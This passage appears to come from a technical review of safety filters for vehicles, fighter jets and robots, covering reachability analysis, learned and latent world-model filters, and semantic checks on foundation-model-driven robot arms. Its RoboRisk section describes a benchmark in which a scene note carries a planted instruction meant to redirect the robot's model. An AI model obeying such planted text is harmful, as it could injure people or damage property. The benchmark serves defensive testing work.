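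In the first test, a person drove the car with a joystick. The filter passed the commands almost unchanged until the driver deliberately failed to steer round corners and swerved towards the wall. The filter then corrected both steering and throttle, and the car stayed on the track.

In the second test, a neural network learned to drive by imitation. The network drove the real car, an expert controller computed the action it would have taken in each state the car had visited, and the network trained on those actions before driving again. The expert did this offline, so it could plan further ahead than it could have in real time. This method puts a half-trained network in control of the car, but the filter made it possible to run the training automatically. In the first round, the network cut corners and the filter intervened repeatedly. A few rounds later, the filter made almost no major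 interventions. The published laps show that one filter can work with two very different task controllers, but they don't provide a failure rate.

### Training at the edge of the safe set

In *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (April 2026), Dallas, Lew and colleagues tested a neural value function on a full-size car. They trained it with DeepReach, which picks training states at random, so few lie near the boundary of the safe set. A predictive controller can supply better examples, as it did for the small racing car with a neural value function, but it has to solve an optimisation problem for each example.

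Dallas and colleagues calculate boundary states directly. A car that only just stays on the track touches the edge while moving parallel to it, because if it were still moving outwards it would leave. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Find a state in which the car is at the edge and moving parallel to it.
2. Find the controls that push the car away from the edge as hard as possible.
3. Run the model backwards in time from that state, using the best controls at each moment.

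The controls come from Pontryagin's maximum principle, which gives conditions that optimal controls must satisfy. For the car driving towards the wall, the touching state is a standstill at the wall, and the best control is full braking. Running the model back t seconds from that state gives a speed of 8t and a distance of 4t² from the wall. Every state on this path therefore satisfies s = v²/16, which is the boundary of the maximal safe set.

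For the racing car, 60% of the training states came from such paths, shifted sideways by up to 10 cm to include both safe and unsafe states. The rest came from inside the track limits. The table compares the resulting failure rates with those of networks whose boundary samples were spread uniformly.

| Network | Uniform sampling | Sampling along boundary paths |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers, 30,000 training epochs | 66% | 30% |
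| Three layers, 30,000 epochs | 50% | 45% |
| Three layers, 70,000 epochs, 4.5 s horizon | 35% | 16% |
| Three layers, 70,000 epochs, 6 s horizon | 47% | 36% |

With longer training, the gap narrowed and the failure rate fell to as little as 8%. That is a large improvement in training efficiency, but 8% is still high for a safety filter. Dallas and colleagues also compared the shapes of the learned safe sets with the shape of the set learned by a larger network trained for longer, because nobody can compute the true set for this model. This comparison can't reveal errors that the larger network shares.

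The car model has eight state variables, similar to those in the friction study on a full-size car, but includes no disturbances. On a closed course, a driver tried to race around an oval with 20 m straights and bends of 12 m radius. The filter had to keep the car within 3 m of the centre line. It used a barrier condition with c = 0.1 and took about 3 ms per step.

The car stayed between the edges throughout. The filter changed the driver's steering by up to 0.6 radians (34°) and cut the torque by more than 1,200 N·m as the car approached the bends. This slowed the car from 13.5 m/s on the straights to 9.7 m/s. Following the centre line of the bend at 13.5 m/s would require a sideways acceleration of more than 1.5 g, while 9.7 m/s requires 0.8 g. The filter therefore had to act before the bend, while the car was still well inside the edges.

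In one bend, the driver steered too little. Dallas and colleagues simulated the same inputs without the filter, and the simulated car left the track. The simulation used the filter's own model, so it is only as reliable as that model.

### Pulling up before the ground

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which saved the unconscious F-16 pilot described in the first section, has been in service since 2014. Like model predictive shielding, it relies on one fixed backup manoeuvre. According to Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, the system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a profile of the terrain. If the two touch, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g.

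Suppose an aircraft is diving at 45° and 200 m/s. If the roll takes one second, the aircraft loses about 140 m of height before the pull-up begins, and another 300 m or so during the pull-up. The system could therefore leave the pilot in control until the aircraft is about 440 m above level ground, plus a margin for error. It waits this long by design. Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* lists a requirement that the system activate only when needed to prevent a collision with the ground.

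According to Air Combat Command, the test programme ended in autumn 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If those recoveries were representative, the true failure rate was probably below 0.2%.

The official count of aircraft saved by Auto GCAS has grown slowly. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) developed the system with Lockheed Martin and NASA. One AFRL page credits it with saving 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, most recently in July 2020, while AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* lists 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reported on 2 December that the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch said the system had saved at least that many when he announced that Israel's F-16s would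 get it.

These figures come from the system's developers and leave out any crashes it failed to prevent, but they are still unusually direct evidence that a filter works outside a test programme. AFRL estimates that flying into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 fatalities and that the system can prevent 98% of those crashes.

### What to assume about other drivers

Unlike terrain and track edges, other vehicles move. A filter treats their drivers' steering and braking as a disturbance, so the designer has to decide which of those actions to include in the disturbance set D.

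Suppose a car on a slip road is trying to merge between two others. All three travel at 20 m/s, each can brake at 8 m/s², and there is no room to swerve. A worst-case filter assumes that the car in front may brake to a standstill and the one behind may never brake. The merging car would then be hit however large the gap is, so the filter never lets it merge. This is the *frozen vehicle* problem, and it explains why some prototypes took the motorway off-ramp instead. Under the same assumption, the filter would classify every busy lane as unsafe, including the one the car is already in.

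The designer could instead assume that drivers follow the rules of the road. If the driver behind starts to brake within one second of the car ahead, the merging car needs 20 m behind it. It also needs 2 m in front if its own filter reacts within 0.1 s. Traffic often leaves gaps of this size, so the car can merge. But a driver behind who is looking at a phone and takes two seconds to react would be at fault under the rules and would still hit the merging car at a relative speed of 16 m/s.

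A third option is to predict what this particular driver will do. A learned model might detect that the driver behind is slowing to make room, so that a 10 m gap is enough. If the model gives this a 99% probability and its probabilities are accurate, one such merge in a hundred will go ahead when the driver is not making room. Accurate probabilities are hardest to get for rare and dangerous behaviour, because the training data contains few examples of it.

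How restrictive a filter is also depends on whether it assumes that its own car can react. Leung (2024), in *Decision-Making & Control for Safe Interactive Autonomy*, separates approaches that allow for such reactions from those that don't, and warns that "overly-conservative assumptions lead to impractical safety concepts". For example, another car that can accelerate sideways at 8 m/s² could move 4 m to the left or right within a second, more than the width of a lane. A planner that must avoid this whole forward reachable set can't drive beside that car for even one second. A backward reachable tube is less restrictive because it allows for the planner's own response.

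### A full-size car and a careless driver

The full-size cars in the two 2026 studies, one by Dallas and colleagues and the other on friction, didn't have to deal with other traffic. *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions* (Leung, Schmerling and colleagues, 2020) included a second driver. In that study, two cars start side by side and have to swap lanes within a limited distance, as when one joins a motorway while the other leaves it.

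The system combined prediction with the worst-case assumption. A planner chose a path about three times a second using a probabilistic model of human driving, and a predictive controller followed that path at 100 Hz. Whenever the worst-case value fell to 0.05 m or less, the controller could choose only actions that would not reduce it further. This constraint is a barrier condition with c = 0 that applies only near the boundary.

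The value function has seven state variables: the other car's relative position (two variables) and heading, the automated car's forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turn, and the other car's speed. Computing it on a coarse grid of about 10 million points took 70 hours. Neighbouring points were 2.5 m apart along the automated car's direction of travel and 0.8 m apart across it. Leung and colleagues gave both cars the same limits on power, steering and grip so that a hostile driver could not chase down the automated car from far away. If the other car is faster, the unsafe set may keep growing as the time horizon lengthens, and the guarantee then covers only a limited time.

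For safety, the second car was at first virtual, and a person drove it with a joystick. The automated car received the virtual car's exact position and drove at about 8 m/s. When the person swerved carelessly into its path, the automated car braked and swerved only as much as the filter required. A switching filter was slightly safer but braked harder and took the car far outside its lane. A controller with no filter didn't react to the other car.

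They then replaced the virtual car with a one-tenth-scale model car, which the automated car tracked with laser scanners at about 4 m/s. The automated car again swerved gently out of the way, but Leung and colleagues call these results preliminary.

The safety value still fell below zero in both sets of experiments, which would be impossible if the model were valid and the computation exact. In one run, it dropped from about 0.5 m to −0.3 m within a few tenths of a second. At −0.3 m, a perfectly hostile driver could have caused a collision, but the actual driver didn't. The value fell below zero mainly because the car in the model can change its steering angle instantly, while the real steering takes about two seconds to move from one end of its range to the other. The coarse grid may also have contributed.

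A larger buffer would not have solved the problem, because it would have had to exceed 0.5 m, roughly the value when the two cars start side by side, and the filter would then have prevented the lane swap even with a cooperative driver. The model also assumed that the other car could change direction instantly, which was too pessimistic. As a result, the other driver could push the automated car out of its lane just by driving slightly off-centre in the neighbouring one. Adding the missing steering delays would fix both errors but raise the number of state variables to eight or nine.

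In some faster runs, the car left the road completely to avoid the other driver. Leung and colleagues added a virtual wall along the road and compared two ways of avoiding the wall in simulation. With a second value function for the wall, the car reacted at the last moment and braked almost to a stop. When the predictive controller kept its whole planned path clear of the wall, the car steered back smoothly. They recommend the second method for obstacles that don't move. However, the calculation for avoiding the other car still ignores the wall, so the escape route may lead straight into the wall. The separate calculations for the wall and the truck in an earlier section have the same problem.

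In another simulation, the controller predicted that the other car would keep its speed and heading. The other car curved into its lane, and by the time the prediction reflected the turn, the controller could no longer avoid a collision. In the same situation, the filter based on the worst case avoided both the car and the wall. This was a single scenario, and a better prediction model might have prevented the collision, but any controller that plans for only one future can fail in the same way when its prediction is wrong.

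### Rival safety rules in one equation

Companies have proposed several rules for deciding when an automated car is safe around others. Leung, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Data-Driven Synthesis of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts*, argue that Hamilton–Jacobi reachability can express the main ones, which makes their assumptions easier to compare. For two cars, A and B, the Hamiltonian from the earlier section becomes

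max over u_A ∈ U_A, min over u_B ∈ U_B of ∇V · f(x, u_A, u_B)

Here x describes both cars, and U_A and U_B contain the actions each car may take. A designer can change these sets, the safety margin, or whether each car tries to avoid or cause the collision.

| Rule | Assumed actions | A state is unsafe if |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case game | Anything either car can physically do | B can force a collision whatever A does |
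| Forward reachable sets | Anything either car can physically do | some combination of actions leads to a collision |
| Safety Force Field (Nvidia) | Each car's set of procedures for stopping | some pair of these procedures leads to a collision |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (Mobileye) | Each car brakes at a fixed rate | the two cars collide while doing so |
| Contingency safety | B follows an assumed motion, such as keeping its speed | A can't stop without a collision |
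| Constant motion | Both cars keep their speed and steering | the two cars collide while doing so |

The equation shows that assuming the worst about the other driver isn't always the most restrictive choice. Suppose A follows 5 m behind B, both at 20 m/s, and both can brake at 8 m/s² and accelerate at 3 m/s². If we ignore reaction time, the worst-case game accepts this state, because A can brake as hard as B. The forward check rejects it for any horizon of a second or more, because it in effect treats A's own controller as an opponent, allowing for the case where B brakes while A accelerates.

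The sets of actions can also represent responsibility. In an example where A merges in front of faster traffic, Leung and colleagues reduce the steering and acceleration they assume for B, the car already in the lane, and cap A's speed. The resulting unsafe set makes A responsible for leaving enough space. In another example, they reduce each car's assumed steering range to a fifth of normal at top speed, since drivers rarely turn the wheel sharply on a motorway.

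Neither the framework nor the paper determines which assumptions are right. Most of the rules also cover only two cars at a time, so they can miss dangers that involve three, as in the earlier example of a pursuer and two evaders.

Leung and colleagues chose the limits in their examples by hand but propose learning them from data. *Learning Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts from Demonstrations* (2022) learns them from recordings of people driving. Leung explains that people usually choose actions that keep them safe, so the recorded states and actions should lie inside a control-invariant set. A filter that uses the learned limits no longer has to prepare for everything a car can physically do, which leaves more room to merge. However, its guarantee doesn't cover a driver who exceeds those limits, such as by swerving across two lanes to catch an exit.

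## Safety filters on robots

A robot's sensors largely determine what a safety filter can do for it. Some robots measure everything that matters for safety, such as their joint angles and the distance to a person. Others have only a camera image and must avoid failures that nobody knows how to write as a distance, such as spilling a bag of sweets.

### Legs and arms

For a legged robot, the basic failure is a fall. A robot that freezes mid-stride may topple, so stopping is not always a safe backup, and the filter needs an active policy that brings the robot to a stable stance. Nguyen and colleagues tested a filter that simulates a game against a learned disturbance policy on a real quadruped. The filter remained effective when people tugged at the robot and when it walked on irregular ground, which the simulator had not included. Falls are rarely the only failure that matters, and the quadrupeds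 in the line-crossing game also had to stay on the field and avoid collisions.

For a robot arm bolted to a table, the failure set contains the states in which the arm touches a person while moving. A stopped arm is outside this set, so the backup policy is to brake along the planned path. The filter computes an outer bound on the space the arm could sweep before it stops, and another on the space the person could reach in that time. It passes the action if the two bounds don't overlap.

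Suppose a gripper moves towards a person at 1 m/s, brakes at 5 m/s² and gets a new command every 0.1 s. If the filter allows one more step at full speed, the gripper travels 0.2 m before it stops 0.3 s later. A human hand moving at 2 m/s covers 0.6 m in that time, so the filter needs a gap of 0.8 m. If the gripper moves at 0.25 m/s, a gap of 0.33 m is enough. Most of the gap allows for the person's movement, so stronger brakes help mainly by giving the person less time to move before the gripper stops. The filter guarantees only that the arm stops before the person can touch it, so contact is still possible afterwards.

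### A hand that must not drop things

A robot hand can't rely on holding still as a backup, because an object can still slip out of its fingers. In *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested a filter on a 16-joint hand that turns and shifts an object to a requested position. They count the object as dropped when it is more than 0.3 m from the base of the hand, well beyond any requested position.

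They trained the task controller in simulation by reinforcement learning, then froze it and trained a second network to add a correction δ to its commands. For every step until the object falls, the second network earns

1 / (1 + w‖δ‖²/16)

The filter receives a reward of 1 for each step it leaves uncorrected, and no further reward once the hand drops the object. With w = 0.5, a step that changes every joint's command by half its limit still receives 0.89, so a correction increases the total reward if it keeps the object in the hand even a little longer. The weight w is an input to the network, so an operator can make the filter more or less cautious without retraining it.

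This filter makes small corrections most of the time, unlike the filters in earlier sections, which intervene only when an action is unsafe. It does not compute a safe set and does not guarantee safety.

The real hand attempted 4,800 goals over 13.3 hours, with four objects and six wrist orientations. It had ten seconds to bring the object within 2 cm and 0.4 radians (23°) of each goal. The controller used either the object's position from a motion-capture system or a depth camera on the wrist. Arrows show the effect of the filter.

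| Sensing | Objects | Drops | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion capture | All four | 16 → 4 of 1,200 | 95.2 → 91.5% |
| Wrist camera | Lightbulb, rubber duck, knife | 37 → 6 of 900 | 79.0 → 73.0% |
| Wrist camera | Wineglass | 51 → 40 of 300 | 50.3 → 47.7% |

If the filter made no difference, a split as uneven as 16 to 4 would occur about 1% of the time. With motion capture, the hand also reached more goals before its first drop, averaging 42.9 out of 50 instead of 31.8.

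The filter helped least with the wineglass and the wrist camera. Replaying the recordings showed that the camera-based estimates of the glass's position sometimes had large errors that didn't occur in simulation. Neither the controller nor the filter can respond well to an object when the estimate of its position is wrong.

Chuang and colleagues compared their filter with learned Hamilton–Jacobi filters, but only in simulation. With the rubber duck, the hand dropped the object in 9.1% of goals without a filter and 4.5% with the correction network, which lowered the success rate by less than one percentage point. A Hamilton–Jacobi filter with a barrier condition had a similar drop rate of 4.8%, but the hand reached 9 percentage points fewer goals. A switching filter did worse on both measures. One possible reason is that many drops happen with little warning. An object in an apparently stable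 grasp can slip after a barely visible finger movement, and a filter that must predict the failure before acting may miss it.

The correction network needs separate training for each object and each task controller, so it lacks some of the independence that makes safety filters attractive. It also did poorly on unfamiliar tasks. When the hand had to pick up a rubber duck and stand it upright, it succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts without the filter and 3 of 10 with it. Scripted arm movements caused some of these failures, so it is unclear how much the filter contributed.

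### Stopping inside known space

A mobile robot in an unmapped building can measure its own speed accurately but cannot detect what lies around a corner. The filter described earlier passes an action only if the whole braking path from the next state lies in space that the robot's sensors have already shown to be free. A robot that brakes at a m/s² and detects r metres of free space ahead can therefore travel at √(2ar) m/s at most, ignoring the time between control steps. If it brakes at 2 m/s², its limit is 4 m/s with 4 m of free space in view and 2 m/s at a blind corner with only 1 m in view.

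If a person might step out of the unseen area at 1.5 m/s, the robot must leave room for that movement as well:

v²/(2a) + 1.5v/a ≤ r

With the same brakes and a 4 m view, the speed limit falls from 4 m/s to about 2.8 m/s. As with the arm, this ensures only that the robot has stopped by the time anyone reaches it. The rule also depends on the sensor identifying free space correctly, and the sensor may mistake a glass door for free space.

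Braking in a straight line is a restrictive backup because a robot may be able to steer past an obstacle that it can't stop for. A value function accounts for such manoeuvres. The October 2026 dissertation *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* trains networks to produce a value function for each new observation. One network takes the observation and sets the weights of a second, which represents the value function for that place. The controller can then evaluate the function and its gradient at every step.

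The dissertation uses these functions to define the terminal set that each plan must reach in a predictive controller, and as barrier functions in a safety filter. For moving obstacles, the filter learns a barrier for the robot and a single obstacle, described by their relative motion, and combines one copy per obstacle. This lets one network handle a varying number of obstacles. But even if the robot can avoid each obstacle separately, there may be no single action that avoids them all, as in the example of the wall and the truck.

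In simulations and in tests on ground and flying robots, these methods avoided collisions better than purely geometric or hand-designed constraints. The advantage was largest with moving obstacles and short prediction horizons. However, the learned safe set can't exclude obstacles that the robot hasn't detected.

### Running the safety recursion inside a world model

Collision avoidance at least has an obvious margin. No comparable formula exists for a bag of sweets that is about to spill, and a camera can't see where the sweets lie inside the bag. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, replace both the state and the dynamics model with learned versions. They build a *latent safety filter* in four steps:

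1. Record camera images and actions while the robot handles objects, sometimes badly.
2. Train a *world model* on the recordings. Its encoder compresses each image into a list of numbers z, called the latent state, and its transition model predicts the next z from the current one and an action.
3. Label the images that show a failure, and train a classifier ℓ(z) that is negative for those images and positive for the rest.
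4. Train a value function and a safety policy by reinforcement learning, using the world model as the simulator.

The recursion has the same form as before:

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max_u E[V(z′)] }

Here z′ is the predicted next latent state and E is the average over the model's predictions. Training also uses the discount described in the section on neural networks. Because training happens only in the model, the robot needs no further dangerous trials.

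Averaging over outcomes makes this recursion weaker than one based on the worst disturbance. If an action leads to a value of 3 with 90% probability and −5 with 10%, the average is 2.2 and the filter allows the action, although it will fail one time in ten. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) optimises for the worst case in the latent space. This improved safety even in a deterministic system, where the only uncertainty came from limited observations and an imperfect model.

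Nakamura and colleagues first tested their method on a simulated car with three state variables, for which they could compute the true safe set. The learned policy used images and the car's heading, and it kept the car safe from 240 of 250 starting states. A policy trained on the true state kept the car safe from 246.

In a second simulation, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. The arm was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks, so a collision check would not have helped. In one recorded failure, the value function was already negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, and they had fallen by step 28. Over 50 runs, the filter reduced failures from 36% to 20% and raised successes from 64% to 80%.

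The real-world test used a robot arm and an open bag of Skittles. The world model was trained on 1,300 recordings, of which 1,000 were random movements, 150 showed the arm lifting the bag cleanly and 150 showed a spill. Its latent state had nearly 100,000 numbers, far too many to compute reachability on a grid. To get a bad task controller, Nakamura and colleagues trained one on demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end while the opening was sealed, so the demonstrations did not show what happens when an open bag is lifted this way.

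With the bag open, this controller spilled sweets in 11 of 15 lifts, often most of the bag. With the filter, it spilled in 4 of 15, and three of those spills were of a single sweet. A good controller spilled one sweet in each set of 15 lifts, with and without the filter, so the filter did not hinder it. The filter clearly reduced the first controller's spills, but 4 failures in 15 are compatible with a true failure rate from about 8% to 55%.

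The same filter also worked with bags of other colours and a different tablecloth. It failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder recognised the new bags but that the transition model mispredicted their motion.

*Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) applies the method to a Unitree G1 humanoid that must stay at least 1 m from obstacles, which it senses with a camera, a laser scanner or both. *AnySafe* (2025) extends the method by giving the value function an image of the situation to avoid as an extra input, so a user can change the failure set while the robot is running instead of fixing it before training.

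A latent filter can also fail because the encoder discards something important. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* points out that the filter can distinguish states only by the information the encoder keeps. If a full cup and an empty one produce the same latent state, the filter must either restrict both or let both tip. Designers can train the encoder partly on safety labels, or add a separate encoder trained only on them, but the labels have to cover the relevant failures.

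### Treating uncertainty as failure

The world model's predictions are least reliable in situations that are rare in the recordings, and dangerous situations are usually the rarest. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show how this can make the filter fail. They trained a world model on images of a car that never entered a forbidden region. The model then predicted that a car driving into the region would jump out of it to a safe place, so a filter that relies on this prediction lets the car enter.

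Their remedy is to treat a prediction that can't be trusted as a failure. They train several networks to predict the next latent state and measure how much the predictions disagree. This disagreement, u, depends on the action as well as the state. Checking only whether the predicted state looks familiar would not be enough, since the safe place in the example looked perfectly normal. The new margin is

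min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

The margin is negative if the classifier detects a failure or if the disagreement exceeds a threshold ε. The constant κ sets the scale. Because the recursion uses this margin, the safety policy learns to avoid both known failures and states that would force it into unfamiliar states.

Seo and colleagues set the threshold ε by conformal prediction on recordings not used for training. For their real robot, they chose ε so that in at least 90% of new runs like the recorded ones, at least 90% of the steps would fall below it. This limits false alarms in familiar situations, but it doesn't measure how many unfamiliar situations the filter will catch, because nobody has a representative sample of those.

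One reachability-based safety filter was tested on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, with 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Failed | Succeeded | Ran out of time | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 58% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 30% | 68% | 1% | 7% |
| Known failures and uncertainty | 20% | 72% | 8% | 38% |

The added caution made tasks take somewhat longer but did not reduce the number of successes. With a different task controller, the filter that covered only known failures raised the failure rate from 44% to 51%, while the uncertainty-aware filter reduced it to 15%.

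Seo and colleagues then had a real robot arm play Jenga, pulling a block from a wooden tower and placing it on top. They replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had brought the tower down. The tower fell in 82% of replays with the filter for known failures and in 8% with the uncertainty-aware filter. The recorded actions don't adapt when the filter changes the arm's motion, so this test measures how well the filter prevents a collapse but not how well the arm would complete the task.

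The safety policy may also have no familiar action to take, for instance when the scene looks very different from the training images. The robot then halts and asks for help. Changing the colour of a block didn't trigger a halt, but larger visual changes did. Halting is a sensible last resort for a robot arm at a table, but not for a robot that is walking.

Measuring disagreement among networks only partly answers the objection, because networks trained on the same data can give the same wrong answer. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on a simulated car, then added a slippery zone that made the car travel 1.5 times as fast. Disagreement stayed low in the zone, and the filter of Seo and colleagues, which relies on that disagreement, let the car hit an obstacle.

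Cao and Bansal instead measure the model's error directly. At each step, their filter compares the latent state it predicted with the one the encoder derives from the next image. It then uses recent errors to set a radius r and takes the lowest value within that distance of the new prediction ẑ:

V_cautious(ẑ) = min V(z) over all z with ‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ r

When the car entered the slippery zone, the error rose, the radius grew and the filter steered the car away in time. The radius starts at its maximum because no errors are available yet.

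This approach catches errors that disagreement misses, but only after they start to appear. That is soon enough for a car that slides a little too far at each step, but not for a tower that collapses on the first wrong push, which leaves no time to adjust. The accompanying theorem bounds how often the prediction error exceeds the radius on runs like those used for calibration, not how often the robot fails.

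### Checking the motion and checking its meaning

A robot can now take instructions in ordinary language. A *foundation model*, a large general-purpose model such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, uses camera images to select the robot arm's movements. This creates failures that checking the motion can't detect. For example, the arm may lower a phone into a bowl of water along a smooth path without hitting anything on the way.

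*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. Its November 2026 benchmark, RoboRisk, has 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a real arm. Some requests are harmful in themselves, while others become harmful because of a laptop on the route, a cat that jumps into the target basket or a note in the scene with a planted instruction. Some also require memory, such as a request to hand over a pan that was on the heat a moment ago. Potential harm counts too, so carrying a knife over someone's hand is a failure even if the knife doesn't fall.

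The paper also introduces LEASH, a safeguard that works like a semantic safety filter. A fast model scores safety from the current images, and the robot proceeds only if the score exceeds a threshold. LEASH runs this check before the task starts, before each action, and before the gripper opens or pours during a longer movement. If it rejects an action, the foundation model has to propose another. A written safety policy guides both models. Arrows show how LEASH changed the number or share of harmful runs.

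| Foundation model | Simulation (276 runs) | Real arm (13 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2 → 0% | 2 → 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5 → 1.4% | 5 → 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1 → 5.8% | 2 → 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 3 → 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2 → 12.7% | – |
| Grok 4.7 | – | 10 → 5 |

LEASH also increased the share of tasks completed safely in every case, and for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol it lengthened the average simulated run by less than 2%. The simulation results are stronger evidence than those from the real arm, where zero harmful runs out of 13 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 20%. Four of the models also completed neither of the two tasks that involved moving a blade near a person, often because they didn't attempt the movement.

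The tests don't show how much of the improvement comes from the checks, because the models without LEASH also had no written safety policy, and Zhu and colleagues didn't test the policy alone. In simulation, the check at the start blocked only about half of the harmful requests, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, guided by the policy, refused the rest.

Unlike a reachable set, a score from a learned model also has no margin that shrinks predictably as danger approaches and no proof that a safe action will remain. The model's judgement can be poor too. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) tested whether models recognise a physical hazard, identify the risk and choose a workable response. The best reference model, Claude Opus 5.5, got all three right in 56.1% of single scenes and 61.5% of longer sequences.

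*CSF* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) brings the two kinds of check closer together by applying a barrier condition to the meaning of a movement. Its filter works with models that turn a sentence into a humanoid's whole-body motion. For each rule, such as not punching people, the model generates one forbidden movement and one safe alternative. The filter computes a margin that falls as a proposed movement becomes less like the safe example and more like the forbidden one, and it corrects the movement if the margin is too low. Each rule applies only when the command or the camera image calls for it, so a Unitree G1 could punch an object but not a person. Across four motion generators, the filter reduced dangerous events by up to 90% and left 88–100% of harmless movements intact. The proof covers only the margin, which measures resemblance to the examples, so it does not guarantee any physical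 distance between the robot and a person.

Robots still need a check on their motion even when another check covers the meaning of their actions. Some of the harm in RoboRisk came from poor control. Grok 4.7 struck the table and a camera, and GPT-6 Luna hit simulated people. A geometric filter could prevent such collisions without interpreting the task.

*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) combines a learned world model with a geometric filter. The model ranks proposed movements by progress and risk, but the filter, a fixed check of the robot's limits, stopping distance and surroundings, can reject any of them regardless of rank. If it rejects every movement, the robot stops, then tries to back out, replan or call a human. The check assumes that the robot's sensors identify free space correctly and that its load matches the model. In simulation,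 adding the ranking raised task success by 7 percentage points over the fixed check alone. The learned risk estimate still missed 14% of collisions, so it would have been a poor substitute for the check.
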